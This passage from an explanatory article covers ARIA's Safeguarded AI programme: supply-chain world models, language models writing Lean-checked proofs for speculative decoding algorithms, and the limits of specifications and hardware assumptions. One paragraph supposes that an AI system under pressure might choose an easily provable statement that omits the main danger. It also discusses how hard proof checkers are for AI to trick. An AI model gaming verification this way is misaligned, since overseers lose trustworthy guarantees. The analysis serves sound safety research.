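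Supply chains are the closest the programme comes to production. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) describes SAILS, a project in which the startup HASH and the University of Oxford develop AI for chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains. A public report by HASH describes synthetic supply-chain data as a basis for models and experiments. In a June interview with ARIA (2026), one of the project's leaders said progress over the next year would mean moving from technical foundations to real-world applications. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists another project, with the drug company AstraZeneca, as active until November 2027.

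The SAILS project faces the same kind of problem as the two machines that overloaded each other. In a notebook for the programme, the research lab Ink & Switch imagines a surge in demand for vaccines during a shortage of workers and refrigerated transport. A decision that makes sense at one site can then cause failures several stages down the chain, so the world model has to include the connections between sites.

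The programme has moved towards the narrow claims that critics find more credible. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so it doesn't show that the critics were right about the broad claims.

### What cheap proofs change

Ammann's main argument for the new tools is that AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. In her example, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line program for biologists, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The example does not show that the new code is correct. If AI could also write proofs of correctness, a program like Lean could check every step, and nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote them.

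In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that this is becoming practical. They had a language model write proofs for 89 published algorithms that make language models more efficient to run, and counted a proof only if Lean accepted it with no step missing. Twenty-six of these algorithms concern speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words and a large model checks them all at once. Such a method is exact if it produces each output with the same probability as the large model alone would. The proofs established exactness for eight published methods, including five for which it had previously been claimed without proof.

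Each proof also records which conclusions depend on which assumptions. For example, one algorithm varies the length of the draft instead of fixing it in advance. This affects only the conclusion about how much computation is needed, so the proof of exactness still holds. When the researchers' software changes an assumption, it redoes only the parts of the proof that depend on that assumption. One new algorithm it found this way was 4% faster than the original and was still proven exact.

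A factory could benefit from such records even more than from the proofs themselves. If a monitor reports that a conveyor is running slower than the model assumes, engineers could see at once that the proof about throughput no longer applies, while the proof that two arms never touch is unaffected. In matrix production, where the layout can change from day to day, they could repeat only the proofs that a change affects. They could also try several versions of an assumption to find the weakest one that is sufficient, such as the lowest friction at which a vehicle still stops in time.

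These algorithms are unusually well suited to proof, however, because their inputs and outputs are words and probabilities, so no one had to model a floor, a worker or a worn brake. Even here, the proof is about a version of the algorithm that an AI agent transcribed into Lean. The researchers check that the proof document covers every line of the program's logic, but they still have to assume that the program running on a graphics processor behaves exactly like the Lean version.

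A language model also proposed a statement of the problem that the algorithms in each field are supposed to solve. The researchers kept the statement once they could use it to formalise a random sample of algorithms. This shows that the statement is workable, but not that it captures what users want. Exactness is clearly a useful property of a decoder, but in a factory, an AI system under pressure to produce proofs might choose a statement that is easy to prove but omits the main danger.

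Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker is much harder for AI to trick than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true if the statement being proved is fixed and the checker works, but IronFleet had bugs in both its specification and its tools. If AI produces thousands of proofs, such errors could affect many systems before anyone notices.

Speeding up proofs also shortens a verification project only partly, because the other work remains. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on the proof and 20 on writing the specification, measuring the machines and checking the assumptions. If AI makes the proof 100 times faster, the whole project becomes less than five times faster. It still takes 20.8 days, and the other work takes up 96% of that time.

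Ammann also expects trust to depend more on the specifications and surrounding assumptions as proving becomes easier, so people will have to audit these carefully. Part of the programme therefore develops ways for AI to show auditors hidden assumptions and unusual cases. This may also shorten the 20 days, although software would still need access to a brake to test it.

Buyers also need to know that a proof applies to the system they bought. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs will let parties who don't trust one another check the same guarantee. This works well for a program, because the buyer can compare the file with the one the proof covers. A robot might contain a cheaper brake than the one in the model, and rechecking the proof would not reveal it. Somebody has to inspect the robot when it arrives and after every repair.
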